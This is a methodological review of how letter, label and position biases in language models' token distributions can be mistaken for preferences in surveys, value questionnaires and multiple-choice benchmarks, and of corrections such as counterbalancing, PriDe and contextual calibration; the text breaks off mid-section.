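# Token-frequency confounds in behavioural tests of language models: when a favoured letter or word reflects the base distribution and not a decision

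## How a model comes to output one letter or word rather than another

A token-frequency confound arises when a researcher takes a letter or word from a language model as a sign of what the model prefers, believes or refuses, although the model was likely to output it whatever the question was. The problem can arise in any test that reduces behaviour to one short answer, such as an opinion poll with lettered options, a multiple-choice exam, or a yes-or-no question about a moral dilemma. A long run of A's can then look like an opinion, and a failure to write an unusual word on request can look as if the model deliberately overrode the instruction.

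### From a distribution to a claim about preference

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, letters or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. A separate piece of software, the sampler, draws one token from the list and adds it to the text. The model then computes a new list for the longer text. A long reply takes hundreds of draws, while a one-letter reply may take only one.

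The sampler has a setting called temperature (T). Suppose a model gives 60% to "A" and 40% to "B". At T = 1, the sampler uses these probabilities unchanged, and about 60 replies in 100 will be A. At other temperatures above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the share of A rises to 69%. At T = 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so every reply is A, and someone who sees only the replies cannot tell whether the model gave A 60% or 99%.

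The sampler might therefore cause some favourites. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, checked this by reading the probabilities directly instead of collecting samples. With a range of 30 numbers and a temperature of 1, a common sampler setting that discards the least likely tokens made the picks only slightly more uneven, by a median of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the unevenness was already in the model's distribution. The probabilities also showed that, in one condition the study kept, the model put only 0.211 of its probability on a valid bare number. A researcher who collected samples there and threw away the invalid replies could miss this, and would be describing about a fifth of what the model was likely to do.

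A scoring rule then turns a model's answers into a preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used 200 American poll questions on which the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans differ. They counted how often a model's answer matched each party's and divided the Democratic matches by the total matches for both parties. A score of 0.5 means the model matched both parties equally often. If a model always outputs the number of the first option, and that option is the Democratic answer on 90 questions and the Republican answer on 60, its score is 90/150, or 0.6, and it appears to lean Democratic. The score alone is not enough to distinguish this model from one that responds to what the options mean.

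### What "base distribution" can mean

When a model outputs one letter suspiciously often, people tend to attribute this to the "base distribution". The phrase can refer to any of three quantities, which may have different values.

"Base distribution" can mean word frequency, which is how often a token occurs in written text. It can also mean the distribution of the base model, a model trained only to continue text, in the context of the test. Although "the" is far more frequent than "Paris", a decent base model will favour "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Finally, it can mean the token prior of the model under test, which is the probability that this model gives a token when the question's content is removed. Researchers estimate the token prior with a neutral prompt, which keeps the layout of the test but replaces the question and options with blanks or filler.

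Word frequency is the easiest of these explanations to invoke and the weakest evidence about a given test. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the usual explanation, that "A" may be more common in English than "D". But its experiment found that some models tended not to output D, whereas earlier work had found a preference for A. The frequency of "A" as an English word would not by itself predict a bias against D rather than B or C.

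In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how well three simple measures predict the probabilities that models give to words in ordinary English sentences. The measures were the word's frequency, its n-gram probability (how often it follows the few words just before it) and its similarity in meaning to the context. Across more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, these explained up to 98% of the variance in the logarithms of the word probabilities.

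The 98% figure comes from early in training, when word frequency had its strongest influence and the fit peaked at 86% to 98%, depending on the model. The fit then dropped, most of all in the largest models, though it stayed above 50%. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because it includes n-gram probability and similarity, which both depend on context. More relevant here, even late in training the models gave common words more probability than the preceding words warranted. These results cover only single-token words and base models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models had not been further trained to follow instructions, and they were not tested on survey questions. A pull toward common words is therefore plausible in a preference test, but these results don't show how large it would be.

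### What post-training does to the prior

Most tests of preference use a post-trained model: a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and please users or graders. They may do this with example replies to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or with rewards for good replies (reinforcement learning). Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out what the ideal result of such training would be. Let π₀(x) be the starting model's probability for a reply x, r(x) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained model gives x the probability

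π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing two replies, A and B, and taking logarithms gives

log [π*(A)/π*(B)] = log [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

The trained model's lean towards one reply over another is the sum of the starting model's lean and a term that depends on the difference in reward. If both replies get the same reward, the trained model keeps the old lean exactly, but the old lean hardly matters if the rewards differ a lot.

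Rewards can also strengthen a model's lean towards one output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to score a reply as more helpful when a base model gave it a higher probability. If the reward contains such a bonus for typical text, then among equally good replies the ideal trained model's probabilities are proportional to π₀ raised to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a lean of two to one becomes four to one, the same effect as halving the temperature. The raters judged whole replies, so applying this to single letters is an extrapolation.

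Real training does not reach the ideal, and some methods drop the penalty. Even so, reinforcement learning can leave most next-token distributions almost unchanged. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, gave a base model and its trained versions the same text and compared their distributions token by token, much as *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) had done earlier. On mathematics problems, more than 83% of positions showed almost no change under a method with no penalty, and more than 98% under a more restrictive one. But the changes were largest on average near the start of a reply, where a one-letter answer sits, so the overall stability is weak evidence that the letter's probability is unchanged. In *Nudging* (2024), positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 50% made up only 11% of the total but over 80% of those where post-training had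 substantially changed the favoured token. The answer letter for a question with no obviously right answer may well fall at such a position.

Training can rarely reward a reply that the base model almost never produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% learned to produce it after some 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. This applies to all-or-nothing rewards; the authors argue that partial credit for near misses can teach a model replies that were almost absent before.

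Whether further training removes a tendency can also depend on the training method. Liu and colleagues further trained eleven versions of one model, whose party scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of opinions could bring any of them to 0.5. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, left them close to their starting scores when the opinions were balanced. The study tested opinions that the researchers had trained in, not pulls toward a letter, but it illustrates how one method can erase a tendency that another leaves in place. Whether a pull toward "A" has survived therefore needs to be measured on each model.

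### A worked example

Consider a question with two options, X and Y, that the model answers with the letter A or B. It is convenient to work in log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other, where 0 means an even chance. Assume that

log-odds of A over B = content + label + position

The content term is the pull toward an option because of what it means. The label term is the pull toward the letter A, whatever it stands for, and the position term is the pull toward the option listed first. As an invented example, suppose the content term is 0.5 toward option X, the label term is 1.2 toward A, and the position term is 0.

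With X labelled A, the log-odds of A are 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, and the model picks X about 85% of the time. If the labels are swapped so that A stands for Y, content counts against A and the log-odds of A are −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7. The model then picks Y about 67% of the time and X about 33%. A researcher who ran only one version would report either a strong preference for X or a moderate preference for Y.

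The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking the question twice with the letters swapped and averaging the results. Written as log-odds of X over Y, the two results are 1.7 and −0.7. Their average is 0.5, which equals the content term and corresponds to picking X about 62% of the time. Averaging the percentages instead gives 59%. At temperature 0, the model outputs A both times, which means X once and Y once, so it looks indifferent even though it favours X. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about position. When the position bias is large compared with the difference between the options, averaging one answer from each order gives the same result as a coin toss, and it may take many samples to detect the preference.

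In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), small post-trained models faced ethical scenarios with four possible actions and output the letter shown first roughly 95% of the time, regardless of content. The researchers moved each action through all four positions and added up the log-probabilities of its letters. They say this exactly cancels the pull towards each letter. It does if that pull stays the same in every rotation, the same assumption of simple addition that the example makes.

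The plain swap has another limit. A came first both times, so the label and position terms only ever appeared as a sum. The 1.2 could be all label, all position, or 2.0 of label and −0.8 of position, and the two results would be identical. Telling them apart requires layouts in which B comes first:

| Layout | Picks X, if the 1.2 is a pull toward the letter A | Picks X, if the 1.2 is a pull toward first place |
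|---|---|---|
| X is A and comes first | 85% | 85% |
| X is B and comes second | 33% | 33% |
| X is A and comes second | 85% | 33% |
| X is B and comes first | 33% | 85% |

In *PageRecall* (2026), which tests question answering over scientific literature, the system chose D on 22 of 50 questions, nearly twice what an even spread would give, but D was also always the last option. The researchers moved the option texts between the letters and took a majority vote. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.84 to 0.92 because four answers changed, but D still won 20 times, and the vote could not show whether the system favoured the letter or its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* acknowledges the same limitation in its own design. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) separated the two effects for surveys by randomising letter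 and position independently.

Swapping the options is enough to test whether the model tends toward X, because it removes the effects of label and position together. To claim that the model says A because "A" is a likely token, a researcher also has to rule out a habit of choosing whichever option comes first.

A working test for a choice is whether it depends on what the options mean and not on how they are presented. If the researcher swaps the options' meanings but keeps the layout, the model should answer with a different letter. It should still pick the same option when only the letters, order or wording change. The model in the example passes this test only partly. It tends toward X, but it favours the letter A more than twice as strongly, and its answer to any one version of the question mostly reflects the letter.

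## Survey answers and the letters A and I

Researchers have used opinion polls to find which groups of people a language model most resembles. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner examined whether the order and lettering of the options could produce such resemblances. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, in which the U.S. Census Bureau asks about subjects such as age, schooling, health insurance and income. These questions don't literally apply to a language model, but the Bureau's data cover about 3.2 million people and so provide a precise human benchmark.

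The researchers put the questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using a method that Santurkar and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The prompt contained the question, the options labelled A, B and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researchers recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, instead of collecting replies, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives 6% to A and 2% to B, its answer counts as 75% A and 25% B. The result leaves out the 92% that the model gave to other tokens.

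### A-bias and the adjusted response

The questions seemed to have little effect on the models' answers, which was an early sign of a problem. The researchers used normalised entropy to measure how evenly probability was spread across the options. It is 0 if one option gets all the probability and 1 if every option gets the same share. Among Americans, entropy varies a lot between questions. Answers about sex split almost evenly, while most people answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. For any one base model, the entropy was much the same on both questions. It differed far more between models, and tended to rise with their size.

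To find out why, the researchers shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that each option carried the letter A equally often. They then defined a model's A-bias on a question with k options as

A-bias = P(model picks "A" under random option order) − 1/k

A model that responds only to content picks A with an average probability of 1/k, however strong its preferences are. On a two-option question, A-bias is therefore 0 for such a model, 0.5 for one that always picks A and −0.5 for one that never does.

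All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. Post-trained models had about as much of it as base models. With GPT-2, reversing the two options on the question about sex could change the apparent population from mostly men to mostly women. Because A always came first in this experiment, the measure combines label bias with position bias.

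The researchers then calculated an adjusted response, the model's answer averaged over all orderings of the options, or over a large sample when there were too many. The adjusted responses of base models had an entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, so content had some influence on them, but their answers were closer to an even spread than to the census. Even for GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, only 6 of the 25 answers were nearer to the census.

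An adjusted response near 50% may not mean the model is indifferent, because a strong pull toward one letter also brings the average close to 50%. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) raises this problem for value tests. If the pull toward A in the earlier worked example were 5 instead of 1.2, the model would pick X 50.3% of the time on average, although the content term alone would give 62%. A strong pull could explain the even results for the smallest models, but it is a less likely explanation for the larger base models, whose answers were often close to even before any adjustment.

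### Why models seemed to agree with some groups

If a model gives every option nearly the same probability on every question, it will appear to agree most with whichever group of people is most evenly divided. The researchers measured the gap between a model and a group with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's probability for option i and qᵢ is the share of the group that chose it. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match exactly.

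A model that answers 50–50 on a two-option question has a divergence of 0.005 from a group that splits 55–45 and 0.51 from a group that splits 90–10, so it looks about a hundred times closer to the first group. Its divergence from a group that splits 10–90 is also 0.51, so it looks equally far from two groups with opposite views.

The researchers found this pattern in the census data and in two collections of opinion polls, one with about 1,500 questions and 60 American demographic groups, the other with about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. The pattern accounts for some of the findings of Santurkar and colleagues, who reported that base models were most aligned with people who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and that models reflected widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In those polls, the first set of groups spread their answers most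 evenly across the options within their categories, and widowed and older people spread theirs least evenly. Any model with nearly even answers could therefore produce much the same ranking of groups, whatever text it was trained on.

### Relabelling B as I

None of this explains why the favoured letter was A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected word frequency, because English sentences fairly often begin with the word "A". In an appendix, they tested this on five model families: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA. This time they shuffled the letters as well as the options, so that A could label the first option or a later one. They drew 3,000 random arrangements for each model and question.

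Label bias and position bias were both statistically significant on most questions, but a sample this large can detect quite small effects, so significance alone doesn't show that the biases were large. The bias toward A tended to be stronger than the bias toward the first option, particularly in the smaller models. Position bias also shrank more as models grew, while label bias remained common at every size.

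Next, the researchers replaced the letter B with I. "I" is even more common than "A" as a first word, so if frequency explains the preference, models should now favour I. The small models did. This is good evidence against the explanations that these models favoured A because it comes first in the alphabet or because it is the usual name for a first option, since in either case introducing I should not have displaced A.

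For a third version, the researchers chose labels with similar frequencies in written English, including the letters R, S, N, L, O and T. None of these labels is an everyday English word. The share of questions with significant label bias fell only somewhat, and most questions still showed it. If frequency were the only cause of label bias, the bias should have almost disappeared. Position bias became substantially stronger in models of every size.

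The measured position bias could have risen without the models becoming more sensitive to position, because a strong pull toward one letter can hide a pull toward the first option. Suppose the pull toward the first option is 0.8 in log-odds and content has no effect. With a pull of 3 toward the letter A, the model picks the first option 54% of the time, averaged over all arrangements. Without the pull toward A, it picks the first option 69% of the time. Removing the favoured letter may therefore reveal an existing position bias.

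These experiments show that the small models' favourite letter depended on which letters were available and moved in the direction that word frequency predicts, but they don't establish that frequency is the cause. The researchers did not count how often the letters occur in the models' training text, and the key comparison rests on just two letters, which differ in more than frequency. "I" is also a natural way to begin a person's reply after the word "Answer:", so a base model might favour it in that context even if its overall frequency had no direct effect. The letter I also looks out of place in a list that otherwise runs A, C, D. Experiments with other pairs of letters, or with languages in which "A" and "I" are not words, could help separate these explanations.

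Other models favoured different letters. In *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024), most of the models tested leaned toward B or C on exam-style questions. Experiments such as those in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) have examined how much of this kind of bias comes from the letter and how much from its position.

### When shuffling the options leaves the answer at A

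Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested 26 open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They asked whether each of 885 statements was true, using five wordings. The options were "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer", and at first "Yes" was always option A. The statements included conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misconceptions, and only about 17% were simply true.

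Half the models answered A to all or most of the questions. Because A stood for "Yes", these models seemed to accept almost any claim. Khatun and Brown then shuffled the options, and the answers of 11 of these 13 models scattered across "Yes", "No" and the rest, which showed that the models had been following the letter A and not the "Yes". When Khatun and Brown read the answers from the letters' probabilities instead of the replies, 17 models chose mostly or only A. After the shuffle, the answers of 13 of them depended on the order of the options. The other 4 still answered "Yes" wherever it appeared, so they were responding to the content of an option, although they were usually wrong.

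Khatun and Brown suggest that the cause could be the frequency of the word "A", a tendency to choose the first option, or both. Their shuffle cannot separate the two explanations because the letter A stayed at the top of the list.

They also added up the probabilities that each model gave to the four letters. For 17 of the 26 models, the sum was practically zero. The "chosen" letter was then only the most likely of four very unlikely ones, and it might be a poor guide to what the model would write if allowed to continue. The same concern applies to any survey that rescales the letter probabilities to sum to 1. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For most questions, no option letter was among the five most likely tokens until they added an instruction to respond with a single letter.

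### Value questionnaires in 2025 and 2026

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as descriptions of models, because they cover models released up to 2024 and the most extreme results came from small ones. Research on newer models still finds that lettering and order affect answers, but A is no longer the consistent favourite. In *RBCorr* (2026), which covers tasks such as yes/no and four-option questions, larger and post-trained versions of open models usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels than smaller and base versions did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found little difference between base and post-trained models, though on different tasks.

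Several newer studies report that models answering survey questions favour options near the end of the list. *QSTN* (2025), which presents a software package for giving questionnaires to models, describes earlier work by the same team in which all nine models tested favoured an option more when it came last than when it came first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often after the researchers moved it to last place. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models that simulate demographic groups, reversing the response scale shifted the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, again toward later options. To deal with this, the study used the reversed scale for half of the samples.

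Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, used counterbalancing in a much larger test of values. They gave 35 configurations of open models 5,144 situations, many of them moral or practical dilemmas, and showed each pair of options in both orders. Their measure of position sensitivity is P(model picks "A") − 0.5, which is the same as A-bias with two options. It differed significantly from zero in all 18 configurations that gave enough valid answers. Ten leaned toward A and eight away from it, with values from −0.11 to 0.16, so the configurations picked A between about 39% and 66% of the time. These biases are much smaller than in the old pattern of answering A to everything, but large enough to decide a close comparison between two values. The results may somewhat understate the bias across all 35 configurations, because the other 17, including many base models, did not meet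 the requirements for this measure.

Commercial models have also shown small effects, with exceptions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models give way to users' opinions rather than how they answer value questionnaires, reports that the first-listed verdict had an advantage of only 2.1 percentage points in initial screening. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. But GPT-5-mini had order effects of up to 23 points, favouring the first-listed option when restating its view openly and the last-listed one in yes/no questions. The general frequency of a letter or word cannot explain an order effect that reverses with the format.

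Some researchers also report each arrangement separately. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) tested each pair of options under two assignments of A and B. The researchers matched the letter probabilities to the options they stood for before combining them, but kept the results for each assignment as a check for label bias. Readers can then see a bias toward one letter that averaging would have cancelled out.

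Personality questionnaires need a different control, because their answers usually lie on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for strength of agreement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items, which describe the opposite of the trait. "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" counts against it. Someone with a strong trait should agree with one and disagree with the other. Someone who favours high numbers will give high numbers to both. If F is the average answer to the ordinary items, R the average answer to the reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then

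trait = m + (F − R)/2

response bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a 1-to-5 scale, a person who averages 4 on items worded for a trait and 2 on items worded against it has a trait score of 4 and no response bias. A model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a neutral trait score of 3 and a response bias of 1.

Meyer and colleagues compared 56 post-trained models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. In the human data, people with higher averages on the ordinary items had lower averages on the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Across models the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive when these were excluded. The ten proprietary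 models tended to be less biased than the open ones but were still more biased than people overall.

Those percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one answer that comes from bias. Reversed items also do not identify the source of the bias, which could be a preference for the token "4" or a tendency to agree with any statement. Only the first would be a token-frequency confound, but either would give a misleading personality profile.

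Not every recent questionnaire uses such controls. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 224 scenarios with two defensible options each. One option expresses a more secular or "emancipative" value (one that favours personal autonomy and equality), and a model's score is the share of its answers that choose that option. The options always appeared in the same order. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the records do not include the pilot's sample size, models or effect sizes.

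This matters because the counted answer was Option 2 in 129 of the 141 items (91.5%) that the researchers could classify automatically by their wording. A model that always chose Option 2 would therefore look strongly secular and emancipative. Option 2 was also slightly longer on average and contained more hedging words, which might attract some models for reasons unrelated to values.

Didenko and colleagues found that the models' ranking was more stable than chance across topics, decision roles, two languages and different temperatures. But a model with a constant pull toward Option 2 would keep its advantage across all of these, so the stable ranking does not rule out position bias. A constant pull cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it would not vary with the decision role. The average share of answers on the counted side rose from 57% when the model had to act as an agent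 to 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour, and the share of Option 2 answers rose almost identically.

The same problem affects their attempt to find values inside four smaller open models. For each model, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between choosing one answer and choosing the other. Inserting this difference into the model's computation reversed 50% to 100% of its choices at the most effective layers. They interpret this as evidence that the choices reflect more than surface artefacts. But the counted answer was nearly always Option 2, so the difference could represent a value or merely the output of one label instead of the other. The researchers plan to repeat the questionnaire on some of the models with the options in both orders, and to count how often swapping them changes the choice.

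## Multiple-choice tests: separating letter, position and content

Exams are useful for studying label bias because each question has a right answer. If the letter doesn't affect a model's choice, its accuracy should be about the same whether the right answer is A or D. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng and colleagues checked this on 20 models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Llama. One of their tests was MMLU, a widely used exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects.

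"Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors" reports how accuracy on MMLU changes when every right answer is moved to the same letter. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and fell to 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%). GPT-3.5 was 14 points ahead of LLaMA-30B in the original order, but 3 points behind when every right answer was A.

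The researchers measured the bias by calculating the model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and taking the standard deviation of the four figures. A standard deviation of 0 means that accuracy is the same whichever letter is correct.

### Removing the letters and shuffling them

Moving an answer from A to D changes both its letter and its place in the list. Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts, so the options still had positions but no labels.

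For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the spread was 5.5 points with ordinary lettering, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Removing the letters also reduced the bias in most of the other models, so the researchers concluded that the label was a main cause. Using other labels, such as lower-case letters or numbers, did not help much. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly did not help much either, and the spread was 6.1 points.

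In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, removing the letters instead slightly increased the spread on two of the three exams. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label bias and position bias had been offsetting each other, so that removing one exposed the other. In LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, the bias was smaller without the letters but still pronounced.

Removing the letters also changes how researchers read the answer. With letters, they compare the probabilities of single tokens. Without letters, GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in bias may come from this new scoring method. Accuracy usually fell too, so the researchers advise against removing the letters as a remedy.

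A model can also favour a letter for reasons other than how common it is in training text. Llama models of different sizes were trained on the same data, but they did not consistently favour the same letter. The preference also depended on the prompt. LLaMA-30B avoided C when it was given only the question, but favoured C when the prompt included five example questions with answers.

### PriDe: estimating the pull and dividing it out

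Zheng and colleagues also designed a correction called PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a pull toward the letter and a pull toward the option it stands for:

observed(letter) = prior(letter) × content(option) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is the same assumption as in the log-odds example at the start of the report. The method then works as follows:

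1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%. Ask each one as many times as it has options, moving the option texts along by one place each time and leaving the letters where they are. With four options this takes four runs instead of the 24 needed for every possible order.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its observed probabilities over the runs. Every letter has now stood for every option once, so content has added the same amount to each average. Z has too, because it is the same for all letters within a run.
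3. The remaining differences between the averages must come from the prior. Exponentiate the averages and rescale them to sum to 1.
4. Average the priors from the sampled questions.
5. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

Suppose a model gives 0.60 to A, which stands for option X, and 0.40 to B, which stands for Y. With the options swapped, it gives 0.86 to A and 0.14 to B. The geometric mean of each letter's two probabilities is about 0.72 for A and 0.24 for B, which rescale to a prior of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Dividing the first set of probabilities by this prior gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 for A and 0.40/0.25 = 1.60 for B, which rescale to 0.33 and 0.67. The model was more likely to output A, but on content it favoured Y, the option labelled B, by two to one.

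As in the log-odds example, averaging the probabilities instead gives a more even result (0.37 for X), and Zheng and colleagues found the same flattening in the models they tested. PriDe removed more of the bias with the same small amount of computation. The estimated priors were similar whether they came from 2% or 20% of the questions, and they transferred fairly well between subjects. PriDe mostly changed answers the model had been unsure about.

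PriDe, like a plain swap of the options, does not separate label from position, because the letters stay in their usual order. It also applies one average prior to every question. If the pull toward A is stronger in arithmetic than in history, PriDe will correct the arithmetic answers too little and the history answers too much.

### Calibrating with a neutral prompt

Contextual calibration, an older method proposed in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), estimates the prior from a neutral prompt with filler such as "N/A" rather than from real questions. The researcher then divides the probabilities from the real question by this prior and rescales the results. If the filler prompt gave 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, the calculation would be the same as in the example above.

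Estimating the prior from a few neutral prompts, such as "N/A", takes less compute than PriDe because the same prompts serve for the whole test. But a model may respond to "N/A", which is not a question, differently from how it guesses on a hard exam question. PriDe avoids this risk by estimating the prior from the exam itself.

Researchers can also divide by a prior when the answers are words instead of letters. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, addressed the problem that some answers are more probable than others simply because their wording is more common. Their score compares an answer's probability with and without the question:

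score = P(answer | question) / P(answer without the question)

Dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the question can overcorrect. For example, a question might ask what bees make from nectar, with the options "honey" and "propolis", a resin that bees use as glue. Suppose the question raises the probability of "honey" from 0.001 to 0.20, and that of "propolis" from 0.00001 to 0.01. "Honey" is then 20 times as likely as "propolis", but it scores 200 while "propolis" scores 1,000, so the method picks the wrong answer. A rare word related to the topic can score highly because the question greatly increases its probability, even if it isn't the model's most likely answer.

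### Counterfactual prompting

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, used a neutral prompt that looks more like an exam. It had no question, and all four options were the word "choice". The prompt ended with an opening bracket, where the letter of the best answer choice would go. They averaged the results over all 24 possible orders of the four letters, so a preference for A could not be mistaken for a preference for the first position. They avoided an empty prompt because "A" is also an article, which makes it likely at the start of a text.

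All five models tested (GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and SOLAR, none with more than about 11 billion parameters) favoured A in the neutral prompt. On MMLU questions, GPT-2 was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. Mistral and SOLAR had a milder form of the same bias, while the two Llama models' accuracy did not differ significantly between letters. A strong prior in a neutral prompt therefore does not guarantee a large bias on real questions, where content may outweigh it.

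For GPT-2, Mistral and SOLAR, a letter's prior correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on questions where that letter was right. Moore and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong causal link. But each correlation covers one subject and uses only four points, one per letter. If A is far above the other letters on both measures, the correlation will be close to 1 however B, C and D compare with each other.

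The researchers then tried to avoid the problem with counterfactual prompting. An ordinary test compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" after the same text. Counterfactual prompting instead puts each letter into the text in turn, as in "answer choice A is the", and compares the probability that the next word is "best". The letter that makes "best" most likely is taken as the model's choice. Because the scored word is always "best", differences in how common the letters are as outputs cannot directly affect the result.

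The bias remained, although in most of the models it was less closely related to the prior. Moore and colleagues' detailed results show that the method does not sufficiently mitigate the effect, but they write in the abstract that it does. The bias probably remains because the letter is still in the prompt. "Best" may be more probable after "answer choice A is the" than after the same phrase with D. Counterfactual prompting leaves this label bias in place even though it removes differences between output tokens.

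The method also lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 56.4% to 36.6% for SOLAR and from 57.4% to 34.1% for Llama 3. A method that lowers accuracy this much may be a poor measure of which answer a model would choose based on content.

### Exams in which one letter is never right

Moore and colleagues also made four versions of MMLU, together called Nvr-X-MMLU. In Nvr-A, the right answer is never A, and each of the other versions does the same for B, C or D. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four. A model that always answers A gets 0% on Nvr-A and about 33% on each of the others, so it scores 0. On ordinary MMLU it would get roughly a quarter of the questions right, about the same as random guessing.

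The results below are for ordinary prompts, in which the model outputs a letter.

| Model | MMLU | Nvr-A | The other three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 32.4–33.6% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5–51.2% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 34.6–41.7% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 59.4–62.5% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 57.1–62.9% |

GPT-2 scored 23.1% on MMLU, which is also the average share of questions in a subject whose right answer is A. Its score reflects the answer key and not any knowledge of the subjects. Mistral's answers clearly draw on some knowledge of the subjects, but its score fell 12 points on Nvr-A. Llama 3's fell only 1.4 points.

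Moore and colleagues present the lowest score as a better measure of a model's knowledge, but it also depends on how the model guesses. Suppose two models can each answer 40% of the questions correctly without guessing. If one outputs A for all the others, it scores 40% on Nvr-A. If the other guesses at random, it gets a quarter of the remaining 60% right and scores about 55% on every version. Their lowest scores then differ by about 15 points because of guessing alone.

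A is also always the first option in these exams, so a low score on Nvr-A could come from the letter or the position. For GPT-2, the neutral prompt with shuffled letters is better evidence that the letter itself matters.

### Step-by-step reasoning and APriCoT

In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) tested whether label bias shrinks when a model reasons before it answers. They used counterfactual prompts with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, asking whether each lettered choice was the most correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes". In one condition, the model first wrote up to 100 tokens of step-by-step reasoning.

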